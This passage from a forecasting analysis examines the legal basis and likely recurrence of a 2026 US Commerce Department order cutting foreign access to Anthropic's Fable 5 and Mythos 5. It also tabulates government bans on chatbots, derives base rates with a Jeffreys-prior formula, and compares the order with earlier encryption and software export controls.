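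Commerce could argue that it needed no new consultation because AI was on the long list of emerging technologies it opened for public comment in November 2018, and that consultation covered every later AI model. This is a stretch, because the list included whole fields such as robotics and biotechnology, and a request for comments on all of AI gives no notice that a particular chatbot may need a licence. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the process and, if not, on what basis it could skip it (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether any other developer had received a similar letter. The answer matters to forecasters because an undisclosed letter would mean that orders are more frequent than the public record suggests.

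The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act. It allows BIS to notify a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as countries under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea.

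This provision covers any item subject to the regulations, even one that is not on a control list, and the government can use it without a public process. The letter stretches it in two ways. First, the regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Second, "military-intelligence end use" is narrowly defined and concerns building, running or repairing military equipment in support of a military intelligence service. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which such uses the models would enable.

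The government's best defence of a worldwide licence requirement is that a ban limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade if Anthropic couldn't tell users apart. Anyone can open an account from anywhere, and a Chinese intelligence officer would be unlikely to register as one. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services, but still calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

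BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. Applying for a licence was therefore a poor way for Anthropic to restore access, and Lutnick restored it through new letters. For the next order of this kind, a forecaster should watch the talks between the company and the Commerce Department rather than the licensing system.

### Whether using a model is an export

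Both grounds apply only if there is an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Export rules apply most clearly to a model's weights. Sending them abroad would be an export, and giving them to a foreign employee in San Francisco could be a deemed export. But users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

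It is harder to tell whether the regulations cover a model's answers. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something they cover, so a reply that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might count as technology. This theory could support a ban on particular answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, and most of what Fable 5 produces, such as cover letters, recipes and bug fixes, has nothing to do with controlled items.

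The letter restricted access, which has the weakest legal case. A deemed export requires a *release*. According to BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither the model's code nor its weights. BIS also explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release.

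Commerce could reply that a determined user can extract the technology through *distillation*, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from a finished program. Engineers can sometimes do that, yet the regulations exclude finished programs, called object code, from the definition of a deemed export. If the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't make a finished program a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot one.

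The department's past advice also seems to conflict with the letter. BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the export regulations. A second opinion followed in 2011, and a third, BIS (2014), dealt with programs that customers use in the cloud without downloading them. According to DeButts's (2014) summary for the software industry, a provider needs no export licence to serve foreign users as long as it does not transfer controlled software or technology to them. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

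Earlier BIS guidance doesn't settle the matter. BIS wrote it about storage, computing power and ordinary programs, and nobody had asked about software that can find a way into a bank's network on request. An agency can also change its position, but it would normally do so publicly and give reasons, whereas Lutnick did it in a private letter. On balance, the letter looks vulnerable where it covers access to the model, arguable where it covers the model's answers, and sound only where it covers the weights. Almost none of the people who lost Fable 5 had ever handled its weights.

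The same analysis shows that this power can't easily reach models whose weights anyone can already download, because published software is generally outside the export regulations. A letter also couldn't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would close the gap by letting BIS control remote access to items as it does exports, with licences and penalties. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill was mainly a response to Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centres, but its wording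 about remote access isn't limited to chips.

Critics of the June letter cite the bill as evidence against the letter, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that Commerce already had. The bill's Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, said that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access (Sen. McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The argument has some force, but American judges usually give little weight to bills that never became law, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm an existing power rather than to create a new one.

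After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. In late June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged its passage. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The outcome matters to forecasters because the law would remove the strongest objection to the next letter.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

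The only known lawsuit against the June letter came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on top of Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to set the order aside. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's description of the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and reports that the company planned to seek a preliminary order to stop enforcement during the case.

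Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models and their answers are informational materials, which the emergency act exempts. Section 4817 forbids Commerce to control technology that falls under those exemptions, so this argument could defeat the first of Lutnick's two grounds even if a judge accepted that using a model is an export.

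No judgment in the case has come to light. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, so there was no longer an order for a judge to suspend. Courts often dismiss such cases as moot, though a plaintiff can sometimes keep one alive by showing that the government could easily do the same thing again. Legion would have had some support for that argument, because Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement without conceding that it had been unlawful. In his statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he announced that the models no longer needed a licence for export, "including deemed export".

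### The November 2026 rule on chips

The rule BIS brought in on 19 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, concerns chips and does not restrict who may use a model.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule on exports of advanced AI chips. An exporter needs a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

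BIS based the requirement on the chip, a physical object that crosses a border, and on what the exporter knows about the chip's use. BIS therefore didn't have to decide whether remote access is an export, and the rule adds no support for the theory in the June letter.

The rule affects models indirectly in two ways. First, it removes the entry for AI model weights from the list of controlled items. The Biden administration added that entry in January 2025, and it was never enforced, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Commerce can still send an is-informed letter, which doesn't depend on the entry. Second, a Chinese developer that runs its chatbot on rented chips in Malaysia, for example, could lose the computing power it needs to serve its customers. Those customers would lose access without any order against the model, so a question about compelled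 restrictions would resolve no.

### How the law changes the odds

Speed makes orders more likely because it leaves the two sides less time to settle first. Anthropic satisfied the government 18 days after the June letter. If Commerce had needed to give 30 days' notice, as it normally does under the supply-chain rules, the new filter would probably have been ready before any order could take effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that officials become seriously worried about a particular model. If half of those worries lead to orders when officials can issue a letter in an afternoon, the chance of an order is 5%. If only 15% do when a month's notice is required, the chance is 1.5%.

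Secrecy also makes orders more likely, because officials who don't have to publish their evidence can act on weaker evidence. But it hides some orders, so the chance of a publicly known order rises less than the chance of an order.

The effect of weak legal footing is harder to forecast. It could discourage officials from sending a letter at all, because they would lose the power if a court ruled against them, but it didn't stop them in June. Once an order exists, the same fear gives them a reason to settle early. This probably shortened the June restriction, but the improved filter and the government's worry about confidence in American AI would also have encouraged an early end, and one case isn't enough to separate these effects.

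Anthropic and the Pentagon did not settle their dispute over the company's "supply-chain risk" designation. Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures well before her final decision. On 27 August she ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally, and wrote that it had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The government was expected to contest the ruling, and Fortune (2026) notes that a second case, about a different Pentagon rule, was still pending in an appeals court. The full judgment took more than five months, far longer than the June restriction lasted, so courts will probably shorten an order mainly through temporary rulings, or because officials fear such rulings.

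The legal arguments matter little for the model question, because an order counts even if a judge suspends it the next day, but they matter a great deal for forecasting whether access will still be cut off three months later.

They also leave open which models are at risk. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests officials could apply. They could restrict a model only if it adds something dangerous that adversaries can't already get elsewhere, which would keep orders rare. Or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, which would expose nearly every leading model. Hoefer expects officials to be drawn somewhat towards the second test because it is much easier to apply, and warns that a series of one-off decisions can become an unwritten rule.

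Commerce could also publish a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that it might publish technical thresholds for models of concern, and Kessler told Congress that he expects more rules on releases. A published threshold would probably restrict more models while reducing the number of letters to individual companies. Because the model question excludes general rules, its probability would then fall even as access got worse.

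## Counting the restrictions already placed on AI models

Between the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 5 December 2026, governments issued at least seven binding orders that cut members of the public off from a named AI model or chatbot. Five countries issued them, and Italy issued three. Only one came from the United States, so a direct base rate for the model question rests on a single event in four years.

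### The seven orders

| Date of order | Country and authority | Service | Reason | Whom the order covered | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2023 | Italy, data-protection regulator | Replika | Risks to minors, misuse of personal data | Everyone in Italy | Suspended on conditions, 22 June 2023 |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy, data-protection regulator | ChatGPT | Misuse of personal data, no age check | Everyone in Italy | 28 April 2023 |
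| 30 January 2025 | Italy, data-protection regulator | DeepSeek | Misuse of personal data, storage in China | Everyone in Italy | No end date |
| 10 January 2026 | Indonesia, communications ministry | Grok | Sexualised fake images | Everyone in Indonesia | Lifted on conditions, 1 February 2026 |
| 11 January 2026 | Malaysia, communications regulator | Grok | Sexualised fake images | Everyone in Malaysia | About 23 January 2026 |
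| 15 January 2026 | Philippines, national government | Grok | Sexualised fake images | Everyone in the Philippines | About 23 January 2026 |
| 12 June 2026 | United States, Commerce Department | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security | Foreign nationals | 30 June 2026 |

Replika is a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, acted against it because it had no age check and gave replies unsuitable for children (*Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, 2025). Luka blocked both the app and the website in Italy. The regulator suspended its order on 22 June 2023, but in mid-July Luka still said the Italian reopening was yet to come. The end date in the table is when the legal ban stopped, and users regained access later.

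The order against ChatGPT came eight weeks after the one against Replika. The Garante's president signed it alone as an emergency measure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine demands. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the ban suspended, including a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age gate. Chan (2023) reports that ChatGPT was available again in Italy on 28 April.

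The Garante banned DeepSeek from processing Italians' data two days after first asking the Chinese developer for information. It sent the request on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian stores and was not subject to EU data law. On 30 January the regulator found that registered users could still log in through the website, and it imposed the ban with immediate effect (the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025)).

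Three governments acted against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, within six days of one another. People were using it to make fake nude images of real people, including children. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) dates Indonesia's announcement to 10 January. Malaysia followed within a day, after earlier warnings to the company, and the Philippines announced its ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

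Sources disagree about when these bans ended. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports that all three countries had restored access by the weekend before 26 January. But Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026) dates Indonesia's announcement to 1 February, and it is the better source because it tracks official acts. The 23 January date for Malaysia and the Philippines comes from *Indonesia lifts Grok ban conditionally*, published by the small news site The Biggish, and could be off by a few days.

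Six of the seven orders targeted a foreign developer. Lutnick's letter is the exception, and *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* calls an outright ban on a domestic company's advanced model unprecedented. The letter is also the only order that concerned a model's dangerous abilities in the hands of foreign militaries. The other six were about privacy, children or sexual images, so they provide little evidence of how often governments will act on fears of hacking.

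### Cases outside the count

Other counts are higher, including one published in February 2026 by Surfshark, a company that sells software for getting around internet blocks and so benefits when blocks look common. *DeepSeek is the most frequently restricted chatbot worldwide* (2026) reports 14 government bans in 13 countries on three of the four leading chatbots. Seven of the bans, all on DeepSeek, covered only government systems or devices in Australia, Taiwan, Belgium, Czechia, the Netherlands, Canada and several US states. Two more were a South Korean measure against DeepSeek and a Turkish one against some of Grok's posts. The remaining five are all in the table. Surfshark did not look at Replika and published before the US letter, so its count and the table's agree once they use the same definition.

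South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek counts as a requested restriction, although Surfshark lists it as a nationwide ban. Fortune (2025) quotes the regulator's statement that it "recommended" a suspension and that DeepSeek "accepted". New downloads stopped on 15 February 2025 and resumed on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Germany's case is similar. It asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek from their stores, according to a Reuters list in Insurance Journal (2026). According to the same list, the Trump administration was debating in April 2025 whether to bar Americans from DeepSeek. No known order followed, so this doesn't add to the American count.

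Turkey's case is harder to count. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that a criminal court in Ankara blocked about 50 of Grok's posts on X on 9 July 2025. Users could still talk to the chatbot, so the order censored its answers but did not restrict the model. However, Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that the same investigation also produced an order to ban Grok itself, which nobody carried out. Since the model question counts orders that nobody obeys, a forecaster who applies its rules worldwide should include this order, for a total of eight. The table omits it because its date and exact scope are hard to establish.

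China's rule on AI companions affected far more people than most of the orders in the table. It took effect on 15 July 2026, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdrew their companion apps to comply, according to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rule forbids services from manipulating users' feelings to lead them into poor decisions or aiming to replace social interaction, and it requires warnings against over-reliance. It is a compelled restriction in the broad sense because it limits what people may use a model for. It doesn't belong in a count of orders against named models, since it covers a whole category of product and doesn't order any app closed by name.

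Two cases from the autumn of 2026 could still change the count. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). If the judge agrees, the ban on minors will be a compelled restriction, but the model question excludes it because it is a state one. In October, Turkey imposed interim measures in a competition case about Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI answers into search results. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Taha, 2026) lists the measures. They count only if they limit who can use the features, and competition measures often deal with how a company treats its rivals.

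### What a count of public orders misses

Is-informed letters are private, so the true American count could be higher, and a single undisclosed letter would double it. This matters little for the model question, which counts only public orders, because past public orders are the right guide to future ones. But a customer estimating the chance of losing access should also allow for undisclosed letters.

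*US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* reports that China generally builds restrictions into its domestic models before launch. It therefore rarely needs to restrict a model after release, and its absence from the table isn't evidence of lax regulation.

Companies also stay out of some countries. Surfshark found at least 40 countries and territories missing from OpenAI's list of places where ChatGPT is available, including China, Russia and Iran. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot, then called Bard, while it dealt with privacy concerns from the Irish regulator. A government can't order a company to withdraw a service it never offered, so these countries should not count toward the exposure. Including them makes the rate look too low.

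Many people use Grok inside X, so they lose access to it when a government blocks X. Surfshark counts at least 16 restrictions on X since Grok's launch, in countries such as Uganda, Pakistan and Brazil, which is more than twice the number of orders in the table. The officials who issued them had a social network in mind, so these restrictions are weak evidence of attitudes to AI.

Any count built from news reports favours famous products and large countries. Surfshark searched for each chatbot's name together with the English word "ban", which would probably miss a regional court's order against a small local chatbot. Small products do receive orders, as Replika did, so the figure of seven is a minimum.

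### From one event to a probability

One US order in 4.0 years suggests a hazard rate of 0.25 a year. Over the model question's window of 1.07 years, that gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.25 × 1.07) = 23%. But this calculation treats the rate as known when it rests on one event. On 11 June 2026, the day before the letter, the count was zero, so the same method would have put the chance of an order at exactly 0%.

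A better formula allows for many possible rates at once. After *k* events in *T* years, the chance of at least one event in the next *t* years is

1 − (*T* / (*T* + *t*))^(*k* + 0.5)

The fraction *T* / (*T* + *t*) is the past's share of the whole period, past and future together. If *k* events fall at random over that period, this fraction is also the chance that any one of them lands in the past, so the chance that all *k* do is the fraction raised to the power *k*. Adding 0.5 to *k* counts an extra, unobserved half event, which keeps the estimated chance of a future event above zero when *k* is zero.

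The formal derivation takes three steps:

1. If events arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing *k* of them in *T* years is proportional to λ^*k* × e^(−λ*T*).
2. Before looking at the data, give each possible λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys, and use it when they have little earlier information about a rate. Multiplying it by the expression in step 1 gives updated weights proportional to λ^(*k* − 0.5) × e^(−λ*T*), with an average rate of (*k* + 0.5) / *T*.
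3. For any one λ, the chance of no event in the next *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Averaging this over the updated weights gives (*T* / (*T* + *t*))^(*k* + 0.5), and subtracting it from 1 gives the formula.

For the model question, *k* is 1, *T* is 4.0 and *t* is 1.07. The fraction is 4.0 / 5.07 = 0.789, and 0.789^1.5 is 0.70, so the chance of another order is 30%. On 11 June, with no events in 3.5 years, the formula would have given 12%. One letter multiplied the estimate by about two and a half, which is reasonable because there was so little evidence before it.

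The 30% estimate is very uncertain. After one event in four years, the formula's assumptions give a 90% probability that the rate is between 0.04 and 0.98 orders a year, or between one order every 23 years and about one every year. The corresponding chances for the model question run from 5% to 65%. Without the half event that the formula adds, the estimate would be 21%, and with a whole extra event it would be 38%. An undisclosed second letter would raise the estimate from 30% to 45%. With seven events, the same choices move the answer by only a few points, so the prior is a serious problem only for rare events, and orders from Washington are still rare.

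The estimate also falls as time passes without an order. If none comes by the end of 2027, the formula will give 24% for 2028.

The formula assumes that orders arrive independently and at a constant rate, and both assumptions are doubtful here. The table lists two orders in 2023, none in 2024, one in 2025 and four in 2026. Three of the 2026 orders were bans on Grok by Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines in response to the same scandal, so a forecaster can fairly count them as one episode. That reduces the 2026 count to two, the same as in 2023, and removes the apparent steep rise. An argument that the rate is rising therefore needs other evidence, such as the growing abilities of the models.

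### When the clock starts

The start date changes the answer more than anything in the formula. Each of these rows counts the same single US order up to 5 December 2026:

| Clock starts | Years observed | Chance of an order in the next 1.07 years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opens GPT-3 to outside developers, June 2020 | 6.5 | 20% |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 4.0 | 30% |
| US controls on model weights, January 2025 | 1.9 | 49% |
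| Preview of Mythos, April 2026 | 0.66 | 76% |
| Release of Fable 5, June 2026 | 0.49 | 82% |

A forecaster has some reason to start the exposure period with Mythos. If officials worry only about models as strong as Mythos, as one of them suggested to Axios, then the years before any model that strong existed provide no evidence of how officials treat them and don't belong in the exposure period.

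The forecaster picks April already knowing what happened in June, which makes the estimate unreliable. Anyone who starts counting two months before an order and stops six months after it will always find one order in eight months, or 1.5 a year, whether orders come once a year or once a century. The method counts the order but leaves out the quiet years.

One check on a start date is whether someone would have chosen it without knowing about the letter. A careful observer in April 2026 might well have said that Mythos opened a new period, but might have said the same of GPT-4 in March 2023 or of the controls on model weights in January 2025, and no order followed either of those for well over a year. Someone choosing among several plausible turning points in hindsight will tend to pick the one just before the event.

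No federal order has become public since Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, although stronger models have gone on sale. At the higher rate of 1.5 orders a year, five months without an order would happen about half the time, so this gap is only slight evidence against that rate.

A forecaster who can't choose between starting the count in April and starting it at ChatGPT's release can average the two estimates. If the April start has a one-in-four chance of being right, the average is 0.25 × 76% + 0.75 × 30% = 42%. That weight already reflects a judgement about whether Mythos changed officials' behaviour, so raising the estimate again later because models have become more dangerous would count the same evidence twice. It is safer to start from 30% and show any increase for capability as a separate step.

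The question itself has a selection problem, whatever start date the count uses. Few people would be forecasting US orders against AI models if Lutnick had never sent the letter, and Italy would look just as alarming to someone who became interested because of its ChatGPT ban. Comparing the United States with countries that did not make the news partly corrects for this.

### Counting by country and by model

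A *country-year* is one country observed for one year. The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, has had 7 × 4.0 = 28 country-years since ChatGPT's release. The table lists four G7 orders, three Italian and one American. Putting 4 and 28 into the formula gives a typical G7 member a 16% chance of an order over the next 1.07 years, about half the figure for the United States.

Including more countries lowers the estimate further. Digital Policy Alert monitors more than 60 jurisdictions. Seven orders across 60 countries over four years give each country a 3% chance per year. Using all 193 members of the United Nations gives 1%, although that figure includes countries where the main chatbots were never available. Italy alone comes out at 56%, but that figure has the same hindsight bias as starting the count in April, since Italy stands out only because it acted.

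The 3% and the 56% are both poor forecasts for the United States. The average country has no frontier developer to restrict and no agency with Commerce's powers, and Italy's record reflects one unusually active privacy regulator. The G7 figure is a more useful check on the 30%, but only a rough one, because none of the three Italian orders came from a security ministry.

*Model-years* are a useful measure for people who depend on a particular product. Five families of models have dominated the market: ChatGPT and its underlying models, available for 4.0 years, Claude and Gemini for 3.7 each, Grok for 3.1 and DeepSeek's app for 1.9, for a total of 16.4 family-years. One federal order in that time implies a 9% chance that Washington restricts a given family during the window.

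The five families will add 5 × 1.07 = 5.35 family-years over the window, which gives a 34% chance of at least one order against any of them. That is higher than the 30% from calendar time because all five are on sale now, whereas in early 2023 there was only ChatGPT. Counting by family allows for a growing market, but it assumes that each new product adds as much risk as the last. If officials worry only about the two or three strongest models, a sixth chatbot will not lead to more orders.

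Developers also sell several versions of each family at once, and Lutnick's letter did not restrict Claude's older versions. If each family has had about four versions on sale at a time, the exposure is 66 model-years and the chance that a specific version is restricted is 2%. This is an average, and the chance differs greatly between the newest model and one that has been on sale for a year without trouble.

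| Question for the next 1.07 years | Orders and exposure | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, anywhere | 7 in 4.0 years | 83% |
| Any order, with the Grok bans as one episode | 5 in 4.0 years | 73% |
| An order from the US government | 1 in 4.0 years | 30% |
| An order from a typical G7 government | 4 in 28 country-years | 16% |
| An order from a typical government among 60 | 7 in 240 country-years | 3% |
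| An order anywhere against one given family | 6 in 16.4 family-years | 34% |
| A US order against one given family | 1 in 16.4 family-years | 9% |
| A US order against one given version | 1 in 66 model-years | 2% |

The family rows exclude the order against Replika because Replika isn't one of the five families. The 34% for one family anywhere depends heavily on Grok, and counting Grok's three bans as a single episode lowers it to 25%.

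Someone abroad who relies on an American model could lose access through an order from their own government or from Washington. Sixty countries and 16.4 family-years make 984 combinations of country, family and year, with six orders among them. The chance that a given country's own government restricts a given family in a given year is about 0.7%, against 9% for an order from Washington. The 9% figure is based on one letter and could easily be several times too high, but even a third of it would exceed the domestic risk. A hospital in Canada that uses Claude has more reason to watch the US Commerce Department than its own regulators.

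The model question concerns one government and any publicly available model, so calendar time is the natural measure of exposure. Using it gives an estimate of 30%, though the G7 comparison suggests that hindsight may have pushed that figure up.

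## Base rates from export controls on encryption and other software

American officials had restricted software exports for decades before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. That record gives a forecaster more cases than the single US order against AI models. Most of those cases differ from the order, because officials usually published a rule that covered a whole category of software, defined by what it could do.

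### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Until the 1990s the US government kept nearly all encryption on the State Department's list of munitions, so companies needed a licence to export it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the country.

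The State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Netscape, maker of the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a weaker "export-grade" version to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days using spare computer time. Americans had to prove they were eligible before downloading the strong version, so many settled for the weak one. The rule covered only exports, but it left many Americans less secure, much as Lutnick's letter led to Americans losing access to Fable 5.

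The rules also covered deemed exports, such as showing encryption software to a foreigner at a conference inside the United States. Foreigners who worked on encryption for American firms needed licences until the Clinton administration announced an end to the requirement in September 1999. The requirement is a close precedent for the part of the June letter that shut out Anthropic's foreign staff.

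The closest thing to an action against one named product was the investigation of Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people strongly encrypt their email. Other people posted it on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad. In 1993 the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which foreigners could buy and scan. The investigation frightened Zimmermann and other developers, but nobody lost access to PGP because of it.

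### How the encryption controls ended

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export keys of any length if the product had a *key recovery* feature, which let the authorities obtain a spare key. They could also export ordinary 56-bit products if they promised to build in key recovery within two years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine. Later that year the government stopped requiring the promise for 56-bit exports to almost every country. In September 1999 it announced that companies could sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers after a technical review, except in seven countries it accused of sponsoring terrorism. It issued the rules on 14 January 2000.

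The strict controls lasted about eight and a half years after PGP came out, or roughly 25 years after IBM first had a commercial cipher to sell, and lighter controls remain. The permitted encryption strength rose as computers made the old limits useless. An order based on a model's hacking ability could similarly lose its purpose once weaker or foreign models can do the same things.

Three lawsuits challenged the controls as limits on free speech:

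- Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued in 1995 because he wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. He won in the trial court, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. That September the court withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In February 2000 Commerce told Bernstein that the new rules let him post his code.
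- Phil Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a diskette of source code that the State Department already let him export as a printed book. The trial judge ruled for the government and declined to second-guess its foreign policy.
- Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. Commerce told him that he could export a textbook chapter containing code but needed licences for the software. He lost in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech, but added that national security might still justify restricting it.

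No ruling against the controls was in force when the government relaxed them. The main pressure probably came from companies, which complained that foreign rivals already sold strong encryption, and from Congress, where 258 of the 435 House members co-sponsored a bill to loosen the rules. But the Bernstein case may have hurried officials along, and its reasoning could matter for AI. The appeals court objected that the licensing system had no firm deadlines, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and offered no judicial review of refusals. An is-informed letter has similar faults, though the court's reasoning would apply only if judges accept that using a model involves protected speech.

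### Published controls on software since 2018

Since Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act on 13 August 2018, at least eight published rules have imposed controls on a new kind of software or on model weights, not counting software controlled only as an accessory to a machine.

| Date | What the rule controlled |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Software that restores a computer after an electromagnetic pulse |
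| January 2020 | AI software for analysing satellite and aerial images |
| October 2020 | Software for designing chip-making masks, and surveillance software |
| October 2021 | Software that designs genetic sequences for synthesis machines |
| October 2021 | Tools for breaking into computers |
| August 2022 | Software for designing the most advanced types of transistor |
| December 2024 | Software for making advanced chips |
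| January 2025 | Weights of the most advanced closed AI models |

Counting items instead of rules would give a much higher rate. A Bureau of Industry and Security list of emerging-technology controls had reached 33 items by 5 October 2020, but it includes hardware and know-how and counts each item separately. EMSNow's *U.S. Commerce Department Implements Multilateral Controls on Six Emerging Technologies* describes a single rule that added six of them.

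The January 2020 control was the first aimed specifically at AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for every destination except Canada. It covered only programs that let users mark objects in images through a graphical interface, adjusted these examples for colour, scale and rotation, used them to train a particular type of neural network, and then found similar objects in other images. A program had to have all four features, so a company could avoid the control by leaving one out.

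BIS gave the software a temporary classification that lasts one year unless officials renew it. They renewed it twice, because the pandemic had delayed talks on getting other countries to adopt the same control, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The last renewal ran to 6 January 2023. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave that end date in June 2026, so the special control seems to have lapsed after three years. It may have ended without an announcement, so a forecaster waiting for officials to "lift" it could have missed the change.

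### The AI Diffusion Rule

The last rule in the table, the AI Diffusion Rule, came closest to covering models like Fable 5. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the rule sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips and model weights. Eighteen close partners were exempt. Most other countries could get chips through approved data centres, up to a limit on total computing power, while China, Russia and North Korea faced almost certain refusal. The controls on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted models that anyone could download.

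Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026. The rule therefore formally remained in place for 22 months, though enforcement was a serious prospect for only the first four, and its main requirements never took effect in practice.

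A market on "rescission" could have been hard to resolve to one of those dates. GAO, Congress's auditor, notes in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that one version of the May 2025 press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while another said it had "initiated" one. GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later.

Dropping this general rule did not make a letter to one company less likely. Just Security points out that an administration unwilling to write broader AI safety rules may have only private, one-off orders available. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic thirteen months after it dropped the rule.

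### Letters to single companies

Because is-informed letters are private, this list covers only prominent cases about software or AI chips:

| Date | Recipients | What needed a licence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Cadence | Chip-design software for one Chinese customer | No known withdrawal |
| August 2022 | Nvidia, AMD | Leading AI chips for China and Russia | A public rule followed in October 2022 |
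| April 2025 | Nvidia, AMD | H20 and MI308 chips for China | Officials approved sales in August 2025 |
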